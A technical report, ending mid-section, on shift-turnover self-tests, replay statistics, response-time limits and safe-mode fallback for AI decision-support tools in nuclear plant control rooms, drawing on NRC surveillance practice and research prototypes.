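# Runtime self-checks and safe-mode fallback for AI decision-support tools in nuclear plant control rooms

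## What does an AI advisory tool do in a nuclear control room, and how can it fail?

An AI advisory tool in a nuclear power plant is software that reads plant data and gives control-room operators a diagnosis, a warning or a suggested procedure. It cannot open a valve, start a pump or move a control rod. Licensed operators weigh the advice, decide and act. Runtime self-checks automatically test whether the tool's advice is fit to show while the tool is in service. If a check fails, the tool goes into safe-mode fallback, in which it gives limited advice or none and the crew works from the conventional displays and written procedures. Plants have long tested their instruments and computers in similar ways, but applying these methods to AI is newer and mostly limited to research papers and proposals. Nuclear regulators said in 2024 that there was no specific standard for AI that aids reactor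 operators' decisions.

### The crew, the alarms and the procedures

A small crew runs the reactor, the turbine and their supporting systems from the main control room. Staffing differs between countries and plants. In a typical US crew, reactor operators work the controls and watch the indications, a supervisor with a senior licence directs them through the procedures, and a shift manager holds overall responsibility. A shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, gives the crew a second opinion on the state of the plant. Many plants work 12-hour shifts. At each turnover, the outgoing crew formally briefs the incoming crew on the plant's status and hands over responsibility for the plant.

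When a measured quantity leaves its normal band, an alarm sounds and a tile or a line of text lights up. One fault can raise many alarms, because a failed pump disturbs flows, pressures and temperatures far from the pump. The crew then turns to written procedures, some of which cover a single alarm. Abnormal operating procedures cover wider disturbances, such as a leaking steam generator tube, and emergency operating procedures apply after a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown).

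Choosing the right abnormal procedure is difficult. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, point to the number and complexity of these procedures at large pressurised-water reactors, and to the time pressure under which operators choose one. They argue that present control rooms supply alarms and raw data but leave operators to combine this information mentally. Most advisory tools are meant to help operators with that task.

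The advisory tool has no part in automatic reactor shutdown. A separate protection system compares redundant measurements of reactor power, coolant pressure and other quantities with fixed setpoints. Commonly, four independent channels monitor each quantity, and the reactor trips when any two of them cross the setpoint. Breakers then open and cut power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods, and the rods drop into the core by gravity. A wrong diagnosis from the tool therefore leaves the protection system intact, but it can still send the crew into the wrong procedure or take up minutes they needed for the right one. Operators may also come to rely too heavily on a tool that is usually right.

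### Fault classifiers

A fault classifier works from a fixed list of plant conditions. Its developers train it on examples of each, mostly from simulators, because real plants produce few serious faults. In use, it takes recent readings of pressure, temperature, flow, level and valve position and gives each condition a confidence score, which need not equal the chance that the answer is right.

A diagnosis display can show the operator much more than a name and a number. Cho and Lee, of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, presented one in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. When the underlying model detects an abnormal state, a button lights up on the ordinary plant display. Pressing it opens a screen with a yellow panel that shows the number of an abnormal procedure and the name of the condition (the example in their slides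 is "Increase in Condenser Hotwell Level"). Clicking the panel shows rival diagnoses with their confidence levels, and a button beside the panel opens the procedure.

The rest of the screen helps the operator check the diagnosis. One panel shows the predicted time to a reactor trip, coloured by urgency. A plant diagram uses red, orange or yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the model's answer. A true-or-false table shows whether the plant meets the procedure's written entry conditions, and a list next to it shows any sensors that have failed validation. The operator can select any item to see the live values and trend graphs behind it.

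The entry-condition table is probably the most useful of these for an operator who doubts the model's answer, because the operator can check that answer against criteria set by the plant's own procedure writers. Cho and Lee have built the interface and expect it to reduce mental load and speed up judgement, but they have not yet evaluated it with operators. It is also unclear whether operators would use the table this way under pressure.

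### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector compares plant measurements with a model of normal behaviour, which developers either train on past plant data or build from physics, and raises a warning when the measurements depart from that model. Because it does not need a list of faults, it can react to one that nobody foresaw. However, the operator sees only that something has changed and perhaps which sensors are involved, so most of the diagnosis is left to the crew.

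Regulators have started to think through this kind of tool. The first cycle of an international project on new nuclear technologies examined an AI application that looks for anomalies in real-time plant data, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. The participants worked from this use case and a mock safety case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). This was an exercise in how to assess such a detector, and no plant installed one as part of it.

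PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the same comparison with normal behaviour and carries it through to a diagnosis. It holds equations that the sensor readings must satisfy while the equipment is healthy. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the heat that the hot stream gives up should equal the heat that the cold stream takes on. In simplified form, the difference between the two is

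r = W_hot · c · (T_hot,in − T_hot,out) − W_cold · c · (T_cold,out − T_cold,in)

where W is the mass flow of each stream, c the heat capacity of the fluid, and T the temperature at each inlet and outlet. This difference, the residual, stays near zero in a healthy exchanger. If the thermometer at the hot outlet starts to read 10 °C too high, r falls by 10 · W_hot · c although nothing has happened to the fluid. PRO-AID computes many such residuals, uses a statistical test to separate real departures from measurement noise, and infers the fault from the pattern of residuals that have moved.

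*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a trial of this case on a liquid-sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. About 500 seconds into a run, the loop's operators added a 10 °C bias to the thermometer at the hot-side outlet of a heat exchanger. After a delay of about a minute caused by the statistical test, five residuals responded, and their pattern pointed to that sensor. Argonne has also used PRO-AID in studies with nuclear operators on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and on plant data from two US utilities. Its list of applications does not include a live control room.

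### Language-model assistants

A language model reads and writes text, so designers must decide how to supply it with plant data. Dave and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID and used an intermediate program to give it the list of sensors, the possible faults, the active residuals and summary statistics. GPT-4 did no diagnostic work on raw signals. The operator could ask which fault PRO-AID had found, request an analysis of one sensor, or type a free-text question, and received a written answer.

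GPT-4's main conclusions were correct, but the details were less reliable. The true fault was F6. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 but left out F5, an omission the paper does not comment on. GPT-4 also wrote that a healthy thermometer's readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. An operator in a hurry would probably not have noticed either problem.

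A Korean project gives the language model a larger role. *Toward LLM-Based Operational Support for NPP Transient Scenarios* (최, 2026), a workshop talk from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, presents software that describes how far each signal is from its normal value and how fast it is changing. The language model uses these descriptions to infer what is physically happening, diagnose the problem and recommend a procedure. The operator sees a chat panel, trend graphs and a list of candidate procedures with confidence scores. The design contains no path from the model to plant equipment.

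최 fine-tuned four models on nine simulated abnormal events at a pressurised-water reactor, using the first 60 seconds of each. The models diagnosed the condition correctly in 93.3 to 100 per cent of test cases. These scores are good, but the test may have had as few as 15 questions, since every diagnosis score is a multiple of one fifteenth. 최 calls for more scenarios before drawing statistical conclusions and leaves the models' behaviour on unfamiliar events to future work. The models also showed a risk of hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in the data, and took 11.5 to 136 seconds to answer. The proposed co-pilot therefore compares the language model's diagnosis with that of a conventional neural network and alerts the operator when they differ.

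Engineers at GE Vernova came to favor the same design as Argonne after working at two gas-fired power plants. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) first used a vision-language model to reconstruct the plant's control logic from thousands of pages of printed diagrams, but only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. They recommend that language models interpret requests and explain results, while conventional software retrieves the technical evidence from authoritative sources. Gas plants have different hazards and regulators from nuclear plants, but in both, a wrong account of what caused an event can mislead the people responding to it.

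### What plants use in 2026

The AI products offered to US nuclear reactors in 2026 mainly help staff with documents, although news reports can give the impression that AI is already used in most American control rooms. *IEEE Spectrum* wrote in October 2026, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted.

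The best-known example is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 with several industry bodies. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA uses regulatory guides, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and it searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning as well as by keyword. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies in a six-month pilot. A troubleshooting assistant is still in development. NIVA runs on a platform called Neutron, which can also connect to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. Atomic Canyon announced Neutron's installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024.

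An engineer using a document assistant can ask how other plants dealt with a certain pump fault, then open the source and check the answer. There is much less time to check advice based on live data during an event, and the data may change before anyone finishes. The checks in this report are for tools that read live data. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants even in the long run, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* article.

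Some AI reads data from running reactors, but at a distance from the crew. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, monitors its five nuclear sites from a diagnosis centre in Daejeon, according to Asia Business Daily's *Detecting Nuclear Power Plant Anomalies with AI and Holding Countermeasure Meetings*. For the control room itself, 최 describes ADVISOR, a Korean neural-network system for abnormal events, as under development in May 2026. *New Method Predicts Nuclear Power Plant Operating Parameters* (Chang and Zhao, 2026) presents NPP-GPT, a language-model system that Chinese researchers built to forecast plant measurements, as a research result. A wider Chinese plan for AI in advanced reactors was at the road-map stage in July 2026, according to the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026). In the United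 States, two companies are adding AI to the simulators on which operators train, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

None of these accounts describes an AI tool showing a diagnosis to a crew in a working control room during an event. Utilities do not announce every trial, so one may exist. The public evidence about live-data advisory tools comes from simulators, test loops and recorded plant data, as does nearly everything researchers have learned about how these tools fail.

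### Three ways to fail

*Degradation and Recovery*, an undated page in a personal wiki, sorts failures into explicit, silent and degraded. The page is a design proposal for a team of AI agents in control rooms and has no standing as nuclear practice, but its categories fit a single tool just as well.

In an explicit failure, the tool shuts down or reports a fault. Other software detects this easily, and the crew knows that it has no advice.

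In a silent failure, the output stops and no error appears. This is harder to recognize than a failure that shows an error, because a tool with no new output may have crashed or may have nothing to report. If the screen keeps showing the last result, a "no abnormal condition" message from twenty minutes ago looks the same as a new one. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the tool must send at fixed intervals. If the signal doesn't arrive, an alarm is triggered.

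In a degraded failure, the tool keeps answering, but its answers get worse. For language models, the wiki page mentions more frequent hallucination, repetitive responses and losing track of the operating context. For diagnostic models, Cho and Lee name three causes: the plant enters a condition unlike anything in the training data, an instrument fails and feeds the model a false reading, or the real plant differs from the simulator that supplied the training examples. In all three cases, the software can keep running normally and return answers on time and in the right format, and the confidence score may stay high.

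This is why a tool needs self-checks that go beyond error messages and heartbeats. They should compare the advice, or the data behind it, with independent evidence such as a second sensor, a law of physics or a test case with a known answer. The crew could make all of these comparisons by hand, and a careful crew will make some, but operators who had to rework every diagnosis would gain little from the tool.

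### A running example

The example used throughout is an invented fault classifier at a pressurised-water reactor. Every 10 seconds it reads the plant data and either names one of 20 abnormal conditions and the matching procedure, or reports that it finds none. It produces 4,320 results in a 12-hour shift, nearly all of them "no abnormal condition" on a quiet day. It cannot control equipment and is not connected to the protection system.

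The tool's designers also have to state where it applies. Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, argues that a diagnostic aid needs a clearly defined range of events and plant conditions, and notes that emergency diagnosis typically begins only after a trip. The invented tool instead covers abnormal conditions before a trip. Its operating envelope is the range of plant conditions in which it is approved for use.

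Suppose a thermometer on a cooling line starts to read 10 °C too high, but the false value is still within the instrument's range. The tool treats the reading as real, diagnoses a loss of cooling and displays the procedure for it, with a confidence score of 0.97. Over the next hour, it delivers 360 results that are on time and correctly formatted but wrong. A heartbeat check would pass all of them, whereas comparing the reading with a second thermometer on the same line would expose the fault within seconds.

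That comparison is a self-check, an automatic test, run by the tool or by separate software, that determines whether to show the advice. Software that runs the check continuously is a monitor. It needs a threshold, the value of a monitored quantity at which the tool's state changes, which here might be a difference of 5 °C between the two thermometers. When the difference exceeds the threshold, the tool enters safe mode, a degraded state in which it gives limited advice or none and the crew relies on conventional displays and procedures. This change is called fallback. The word "safe" describes only the tool, because fallback does not change how the reactor is running or fix any fault in it.

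The 5 °C threshold is a compromise between missed faults, in which no monitor stops unsound advice, and false fallbacks, in which the crew loses sound advice. A threshold of 15 °C would have let all 360 wrong results through. At half a degree, ordinary differences between two healthy thermometers would repeatedly trigger false fallbacks. Even a monitor that wrongly rejects only one result in a thousand would do so about four times in a 12-hour shift.

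## What can be tested at each shift change, and what does a pass show?

Control-room crews already check instruments every shift, and a test of an advisory tool could follow a similar routine. The closest precedents are crew handovers, periodic tests of reactor protection equipment and the self-tests inside digital safety systems. These practices are established for other equipment, but applying them to an AI tool is a proposal.

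### Handover and instrument checks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued requirements for shift turnover procedures after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to its *Task I.C Operating Procedures*. The details vary by plant, but typically each incoming operator personally verifies the important readings before taking over, and the outgoing operator stays until the replacement understands the state of the plant. If the plant needs continuous attention, the crews wait for a quieter moment or hand over one position at a time. *Using Turnover Checklists* recommends listing the documents to review, leaving space to record each review, and updating the checklist during the shift.

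A plant's licence requires some instrument checks. In the US, the licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the tests, called surveillances, that show whether required equipment works. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, a template that plants adapt, define a channel check as a "qualitative assessment, by observation" of how an instrument channel behaves during operation. Where possible, the operator compares the channel's reading with those of independent channels that measure the same quantity.

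Most instruments that can trip the reactor have a default channel check interval of 12 hours, which is about one shift at many plants. A plant can instead set its own interval under a control program in its licence. *Minimum Frequencies for Checks, Calibrations and Test of Instrument Channels*, a table from one plant's specifications, lists "each shift" for the containment pressure channels.

A channel check is a quick, fairly crude test that the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) describes as a way to detect gross failures between calibrations. Plant staff decide how closely the channels must agree, based on the instruments' uncertainty and how precisely an operator can read them. An operator comparing four pressure channels will notice if one reads well below the others, but not if all four have drifted by the same amount.

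More thorough tests happen less often. These are the NRC's default intervals for the reactor trip system:

| Test | What plant staff do | Default interval |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compare readings that should agree | 12 hours |
| Heat-balance comparison | Compare the power reading from neutron detectors with a heat-balance calculation | 24 hours |
| Actuation logic test | Apply combinations of inputs to the trip logic and verify the output | 92 days, staggered |
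| Channel operational test | Inject a signal near the sensor and verify alarms and trip setpoints | 184 days |
| Channel calibration | Adjust the channel against known values | 18 months |
| Response-time test | Time the trip from the sensor to loss of power at the control-rod grippers | 18 months, staggered |

"Staggered" means staff test one of several redundant parts in each interval. With two sets of trip logic and a 92-day interval, staff test each set every 184 days.

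### Self-tests in digital equipment

Digital safety equipment also tests itself. The NRC's *Guidance on Self-Test and Surveillance Test Provisions* (2016) tells the agency's reviewers to expect self-tests when a computer-based system starts and, in most cases, continuously after that. Typical self-tests check memory, communication links, the processor and data integrity. Many systems also have a watchdog timer, which runs out if the main program stops resetting it.

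The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns safety systems, though it provides for similar reviews of other systems where necessary. Two of its cautions matter for an AI tool: self-tests are most effective at finding random hardware failures, and the reasoning used to set test intervals for hardware does not carry over directly to software.

Simple arithmetic explains the second caution. Suppose a part fails at random at a constant rate λ, and staff test it every T hours. A failure will on average go unnoticed for half an interval, so the part is out of action without anyone knowing for a fraction of time of about

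λT / 2

A component that fails once per 10,000 hours and is tested every 30 days has an undetected fault 3.6 per cent of the time on average. Testing it every 12 hours cuts this to 0.06 per cent. A design error in software, by contrast, is there from the day of installation, and if a test misses it once, running the same test more often will not help.

Self-tests can introduce faults because they add code. The NRC therefore wants the gain in detection to outweigh the added risk of failure, and it wants periodic tests to verify the self-tests as well.

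Utilities have been trying to reduce scheduled testing of digital equipment. Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia, asked for fewer surveillance requirements for their digital protection system in its *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System* (2019). Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several partners have studied how plants could justify testing equipment less often when it has self-diagnostics and online monitoring.

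The NRC has allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace analogue safety systems with a single digital protection system. The licence changes also remove several surveillance requirements. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026) gives the approval date as January 2026, and the NRC describes Limerick as the first operating US plant allowed to make such a retrofit. Constellation's *Digital Infrastructure Modernization* (2024) lists "inter-channel checks" among the functions of the plant's new digital systems, so software may take over some comparisons that operators now make by eye.

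A shift test with a long list of manual steps would go against this trend. Software should run nearly all of the test, and the crew should only have to read the result.

### A shift test for the running example

The table below lists seven steps that the fault classifier could go through at each shift turnover. Both the classifier and the pass conditions are invented. The last column gives the closest established practice for other equipment.

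| Step | Pass condition | Closest established practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | The checksum of the tool's files matches the approved value | Memory and data-integrity self-tests |
| 2. Inputs | All 200 signals are less than 10 seconds old, and a sample of 10 matches the control-board readings | Channel check |
| 3. Replay | 20 stored events produce the approved answers | Channel operational test, actuation logic test |
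| 4. Response time | Every replay answer arrives within the limit | Response-time test |
| 5. Safe-mode trial | An implausible input removes the advice and brings up the safe-mode notice | Periodic verification of self-tests |
| 6. Trial log entry | The tool writes an entry, and separate software reads it back | No close equivalent in the NRC's test guidance |
| 7. Acknowledgement | The incoming supervisor records the result | Turnover checklist |

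A checksum, a short value that software computes from a file's contents, can show whether the tool's files match the approved version. With a modern cryptographic method, a change to a single model weight will almost certainly produce a different value. The checksum should cover the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the thresholds and the table that links each condition to a procedure. If that table is out of date, a correct diagnosis can open the wrong procedure. The plant also needs to keep the approved value where the tool cannot overwrite it, because a faulty update could otherwise replace both the files and the approved value.

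**Inputs.** The crew's channel check compares instruments with each other but does not check the signals that reach the tool. A data link can freeze and keep sending the last good reading with a new time stamp. Software can often catch this because real measurements fluctuate slightly. Swapped labels on two thermometers are harder to spot, since both values are current and plausible. Comparing a different 10 of the 200 signals with the control board at each turnover would cover them all in 10 days.

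The replay test uses a stored recording of plant data with a known answer for each of the 20 conditions. In a channel operational test, the NRC wants the test signal to enter as close to the sensor as practicable. For the tool, that point is probably the interface where plant data arrives. Feeding the recordings straight into the model would skip the software that scales and arranges the readings, which is a likely place for errors.

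Replaying 20 cases at one per 10-second cycle takes 200 seconds and replaces 20 of the shift's 4,320 results. Meanwhile, the display must show clearly that a test is running, because operators could otherwise mistake a replayed loss of cooling for a real one. The NRC asks for a similar continuous indication when a test takes part of a safety system out of action. It also advises against makeshift arrangements such as temporary changes to code or data, so the tool should have a permanent replay input. Engineers could avoid the interruption by testing a spare copy, but that would not test the copy the operators use.

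**Response time.** Replay also measures the time from when the data arrives to when the answer appears on the screen. The limit depends on how quickly the crew needs the advice.

The safe-mode trial feeds the tool a deliberately bad input, such as a coolant temperature far outside the instrument's range, because a monitor can fail silently, just as the tool can. If the tool has six monitors and there are two turnovers a day, testing one monitor at each turnover covers all of them in three days. Someone has to look at the screen during the trial, because software can confirm that it sent the safe-mode notice but not that the notice is visible.

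**Log and acknowledgement.** A full disk or a lost network connection can stop logging without affecting the advice, so the test writes a trial entry and reads it back from storage. The incoming supervisor then sees a short summary of the tool's version, the test time and result, and any faults from the previous shift. The supervisor's acknowledgement confirms only that the new crew knows the tool's status, and does not make the supervisor responsible for judging the model.

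Most of these checks could run more often than once a shift. Software can check the age of every input on every cycle and recompute the checksum every hour. A tool that relied on the shift test alone could fail a minute after passing and keep giving bad advice until the next test almost 12 hours later. Shift change is still the right time for the steps that need a person, and testing then gives the incoming crew a recent result.

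### What replay can find

The classifier in the example is frozen (its weights no longer change) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same answer). If it diagnosed all 20 stored events correctly on the day of approval, it should do so at every later turnover. A different answer means something in or around the model has changed.

Replay is a good way to detect corrupted files, failing memory, a changed software library or an error in how inputs are scaled. The test should compare confidence scores as well as diagnoses. Some processors add numbers in varying order, which can change the last digits of a score, so a small tolerance is reasonable. But if a case that scored 0.97 at approval now scores 0.91, engineers should investigate even if the diagnosis is still correct.

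Replaying the library's 20 cases cannot show that the model is competent on events outside the library. With two shift changes a day, a year of passes gives 14,600 correct answers, but these are the same 20 answers repeated 730 times. If the model confuses a small steam leak with a faulty level sensor, and the library has no such case, the tool will still pass every time.

The replay also can't detect the thermometer that reads 10 °C too high, because the stored events come with their own temperature readings. The tool can pass the replay and then misdiagnose the live plant a few seconds later. The input step might catch the fault, but only if it compares the thermometer with another one. Comparing the tool's reading with the control board's won't reveal the fault if both come from the faulty thermometer.

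Designers can partly close this gap by adding cases in which the tool should withhold advice. One case could include the biased thermometer, and another could include a plant condition outside the operating envelope. These cases test the monitors together with the model, and a tool that gave a confident diagnosis would fail.

### Language models and changing test cases

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Engineers can turn off this random choice, but how the computer groups and processes requests may still change the output. One correct replay is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic classifier. A model that misdiagnoses a certain event one time in ten would still pass a single replay of it 90 per cent of the time. Five replays would produce at least one wrong diagnosis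 about 41 per cent of the time, and 20 would do so about 88 per cent of the time.

A language model's response can also depend on how a request is worded. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Because the requests were harmful, the figures do not carry over to plant diagnosis, but they do suggest that a replay set for a language model should include several wordings of each question.

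At the speeds that 최 measured for the Korean models, running 20 cases would take about 4 to 45 minutes, and five repeats at the slowest speed would take almost four hours. Marking the answers is also harder, because comparing a diagnosis with the expected one, which software can do, would miss an error in a written explanation, such as GPT-4's omission in the Argonne trial. If a supplier hosts the model and updates it remotely, the plant has no fixed file to check, which is a strong reason to install a frozen version on site.

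The plant can change the test cases from shift to shift for any kind of model. At 20 events per turnover, a library of 600 would take 15 days to run. Rotating the cases exercises more of the software and makes it harder for developers to tune the tool to a familiar test. However, if engineers already ran all 600 events on a deterministic model before approval, rotation adds no new evidence about the model's competence.

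New evidence requires new cases, which a simulator can generate by varying the reactor power, the size of a leak, the age of the fuel and the noise on each sensor. The correct answer is usually known because the simulator inserted the fault. Very small faults are an exception, since a leak too small to affect any reading has no clear correct diagnosis. More broadly, the simulator may not match the plant.

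If the tool gets a fixed case wrong, something has changed since approval and the tool should not be in use. A failure on a new case may instead come from a weakness that was already there at approval but that nobody had found. Engineers need to assess how serious the weakness is, which is hard to do during a turnover. It makes more sense to run new cases on a separate copy during the day and keep the shift test for the fixed set.

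### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the tool gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of all the events it might face. If engineers draw n independent cases at random from those events, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool passes all 20 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14 per cent, because a tool with a higher failure rate would pass all 20 less than 5 per cent of the time. For a larger number of cases, n, the bound is close to 3/n.

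| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Passing 20 cases is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, because a tool that fails on one event in ten would pass all 20 randomly chosen cases about 12 per cent of the time. One failure in 20 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 22 per cent.

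The bound also applies to the average failure rate over the mix of cases. A tool that always missed one rare condition would still have a low average failure rate if that condition seldom appeared in the sample. With one case for each of the 20 conditions, the upper bound for each condition is 95 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent for each condition would take 299 cases per condition without a failure, or 5,980 in total.

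The formula does not apply to hand-picked cases. Engineers tend to choose clear, well-understood events for a replay library, and a model will probably do better on those than on a random sample. The formula also does not apply to twenty versions of one simulator run with slightly different noise, because they are not independent. Levy and Perl make the general point that statistical verification is only as reliable as its sampling.

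They also propose a way to get more information from each case: make many small random changes to the input and record the highest score the model gives any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the method can estimate the chance that a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen limit, even if none did in the test. They cite a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in which the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent. But the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. The method also measures only how stable the model is around known cases, so it would not find a fault type that the library lacks.

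False alarms need a separate test, using data from normal operation. To show that the tool gives fewer than one false diagnosis per shift, testers would need about 13,000 independent normal results without an error. Three shifts of normal operation produce almost that many results, but readings taken 10 seconds apart are nearly identical, so they are not independent.

### Pooling results from several shifts

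Fifteen shifts with 20 new cases each give 300 cases in about a week, enough for a bound of 1 per cent if there are no failures. Pooling them is valid if the model, its software and its thresholds stayed the same, and if every case was a fresh random draw from the same range of events. Engineers also have to decide in advance how many cases to run. If they stop as soon as the results look good, the bound will be too optimistic.

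Every failure has to count, and one failure in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If developers then correct the model, they have a new version and the count starts again. They can rerun the other 299 cases on it, but the case that led to the correction no longer counts as independent evidence.

Changes in the plant can also end a series. New fuel, a replacement pump or a recalibrated instrument may alter the data enough that last month's cases no longer represent the data the tool will receive.

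Running the same 20 cases at every shift change provides evidence about the hardware and the installation, because files or memory can become corrupted on any shift. If all 730 tests in a year pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a detectable fault at any one shift change is about 0.4 per cent. Repeating the cases adds no evidence about the competence of a deterministic model. For a language model, repeated runs can also show how often it fails on a particular case, but not how it would do on others.

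### Crew time at turnover

The test takes attention away from other work at a busy time. A supervisor who is watching a trial change to safe mode is not listening to the handover briefing. This matters more than the total time spent, which with two turnovers a day is about 12 hours a year for a one-minute test and about 122 hours for a ten-minute test.

One solution is to start the test about half an hour before the turnover. The outgoing crew watches the safe-mode trial, and the incoming supervisor only has to read and acknowledge the summary. If an alarm comes in during the test, the software should stop the replay and return to live data at once. If an event is already under way, the crew should postpone the test and mark the tool as untested for the new shift. There is precedent for some flexibility in the NRC's standard specifications, which allow 1.25 times the normal interval between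 surveillances, or 15 hours for a 12-hour check.

Supervisors will probably also start to acknowledge the summaries without reading them, because if the tool fails once a year, 729 of the 730 summaries will show a pass. Asking them to type a detail from the summary might help, but it could just as easily become another habit. It would be better to keep the summary to one line after a pass and make a failure look completely different. False failures also need to be rare. A test that wrongly failed one time in 100 would do so about seven times a year, and crews might learn to dismiss it.

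### When the tool fails its test

Under the NRC's template, when reactor protection equipment fails a surveillance test, the plant no longer meets the operating condition that the test supports. The crew must then take specified actions within set times, which can end in a shutdown. If an instrument's trip setpoint has drifted outside its tolerance, staff must confirm that the channel works properly before returning it to service.

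An advisory tool that no licence condition depends on can have a much simpler rule, which is that it stays in safe mode if it fails the version, replay or safe-mode step. The same rule could cover a failed log entry, because nobody could review the advice later, though it might still be sound. It is less clear whether one stale signal out of 200 should keep the tool in safe mode, because some diagnoses may not depend on that signal.

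The failure must be obvious to the crew. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, warns that degraded digital systems can affect how operators perform. A tool that failed its test but kept an old diagnosis on the screen would pose this danger. The outgoing crew should also mention the failure in the briefing and write it on the turnover checklist.

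Crews may be tempted to rerun a failed test until it passes, which can hide a real problem. A deterministic model should give the same answer to identical inputs, so a pass after a failure points to an intermittent hardware or software fault, and the tool should stay in safe mode until engineers have found it. With a language model, retesting can hide a poor success rate, because a model that answers a case correctly 80 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts. The plant should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and record them all.

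If staff forget a required surveillance, the NRC's template allows the plant at least 24 hours to perform it before declaring the condition unmet, provided they can reasonably expect the equipment to pass. This extra time can prevent an unnecessary shutdown. Withdrawing an advisory tool is far less disruptive, so there is little reason to allow the same delay. The tool could stay in safe mode until the crew has time for the test.

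A failure also means that up to 4,320 results from the previous shift may be unsound, because the fault could have appeared at any time since the last pass. Most of those results will be "no abnormal condition", but they still matter if the crew took them as a sign that a strange reading was harmless. Before the outgoing crew leaves, the two supervisors should use the plant's own instruments to check any decisions that relied on the tool.

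## How slow may an answer be before it should be withheld?

A late diagnosis can do harm if the crew waited for it instead of working through the procedures. The limit on response time therefore depends on how long the crew has to act and how long they would take to diagnose the problem without the tool.

### Working out the limit

Nuclear regulators already compare the time available with the time required for operator actions that a plant's safety analysis relies on. In chapter 18 of its *Standard Review Plan*, the NRC (2016) tells its reviewers that the time available must exceed the time operators require, with a justified margin for uncertainty. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers work outside the control room after a fire, measures the available time from the cue for an action to the point when harm follows if nobody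 acts. The American Nuclear Society's standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), gives methods for calculating and validating the time that manual actions require. All three documents deal with operators' actions, and applying the same comparison to an AI tool is a proposal.

Suppose that for one abnormal condition in the running example, the crew has 600 seconds from the first alarm. Diagnosis without the tool takes 330 seconds and the action takes 180. The crew also needs 60 seconds to notice that the tool has timed out and switch to the conventional displays. The longest it can afford to wait for an answer is

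L = T_available − T_diagnosis − T_action − T_switch = 600 − 330 − 180 − 60 = 30 seconds

If the tool has not answered after 30 seconds, it should enter safe mode and withhold any later answer. If an answer arrives at 30 seconds but looks wrong, the crew has 60 seconds to reject it before the crew must start its own diagnosis.

The model has less than the full 30 seconds to produce an answer. The tool reads plant data every 10 seconds, so up to 10 seconds can pass before it reads the change that set off the alarm, which can leave only 20 seconds to compute and display the answer. Some models also need data collected over time as an event develops. The Korean models that 최 tested used the first 60 seconds of each event. If the alarm came early in that period, waiting for the remaining data could take longer than the entire 30-second limit.

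Each of the 20 conditions has its own time limit, and the tool cannot determine which one applies until it has made a diagnosis. The simplest solution is to use the shortest limit for all of them.

### Margins and slow crews

The 30-second limit leaves no margin. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. The NRC also looks more closely at actions with less than 30 minutes to spare. Its fire guidance gives an example in which experts doubled the time measured in a demonstration, though the NRC does not present this as a general rule. Doubling the 510 seconds for diagnosis and action would give 1,020 seconds, far more than the crew has.

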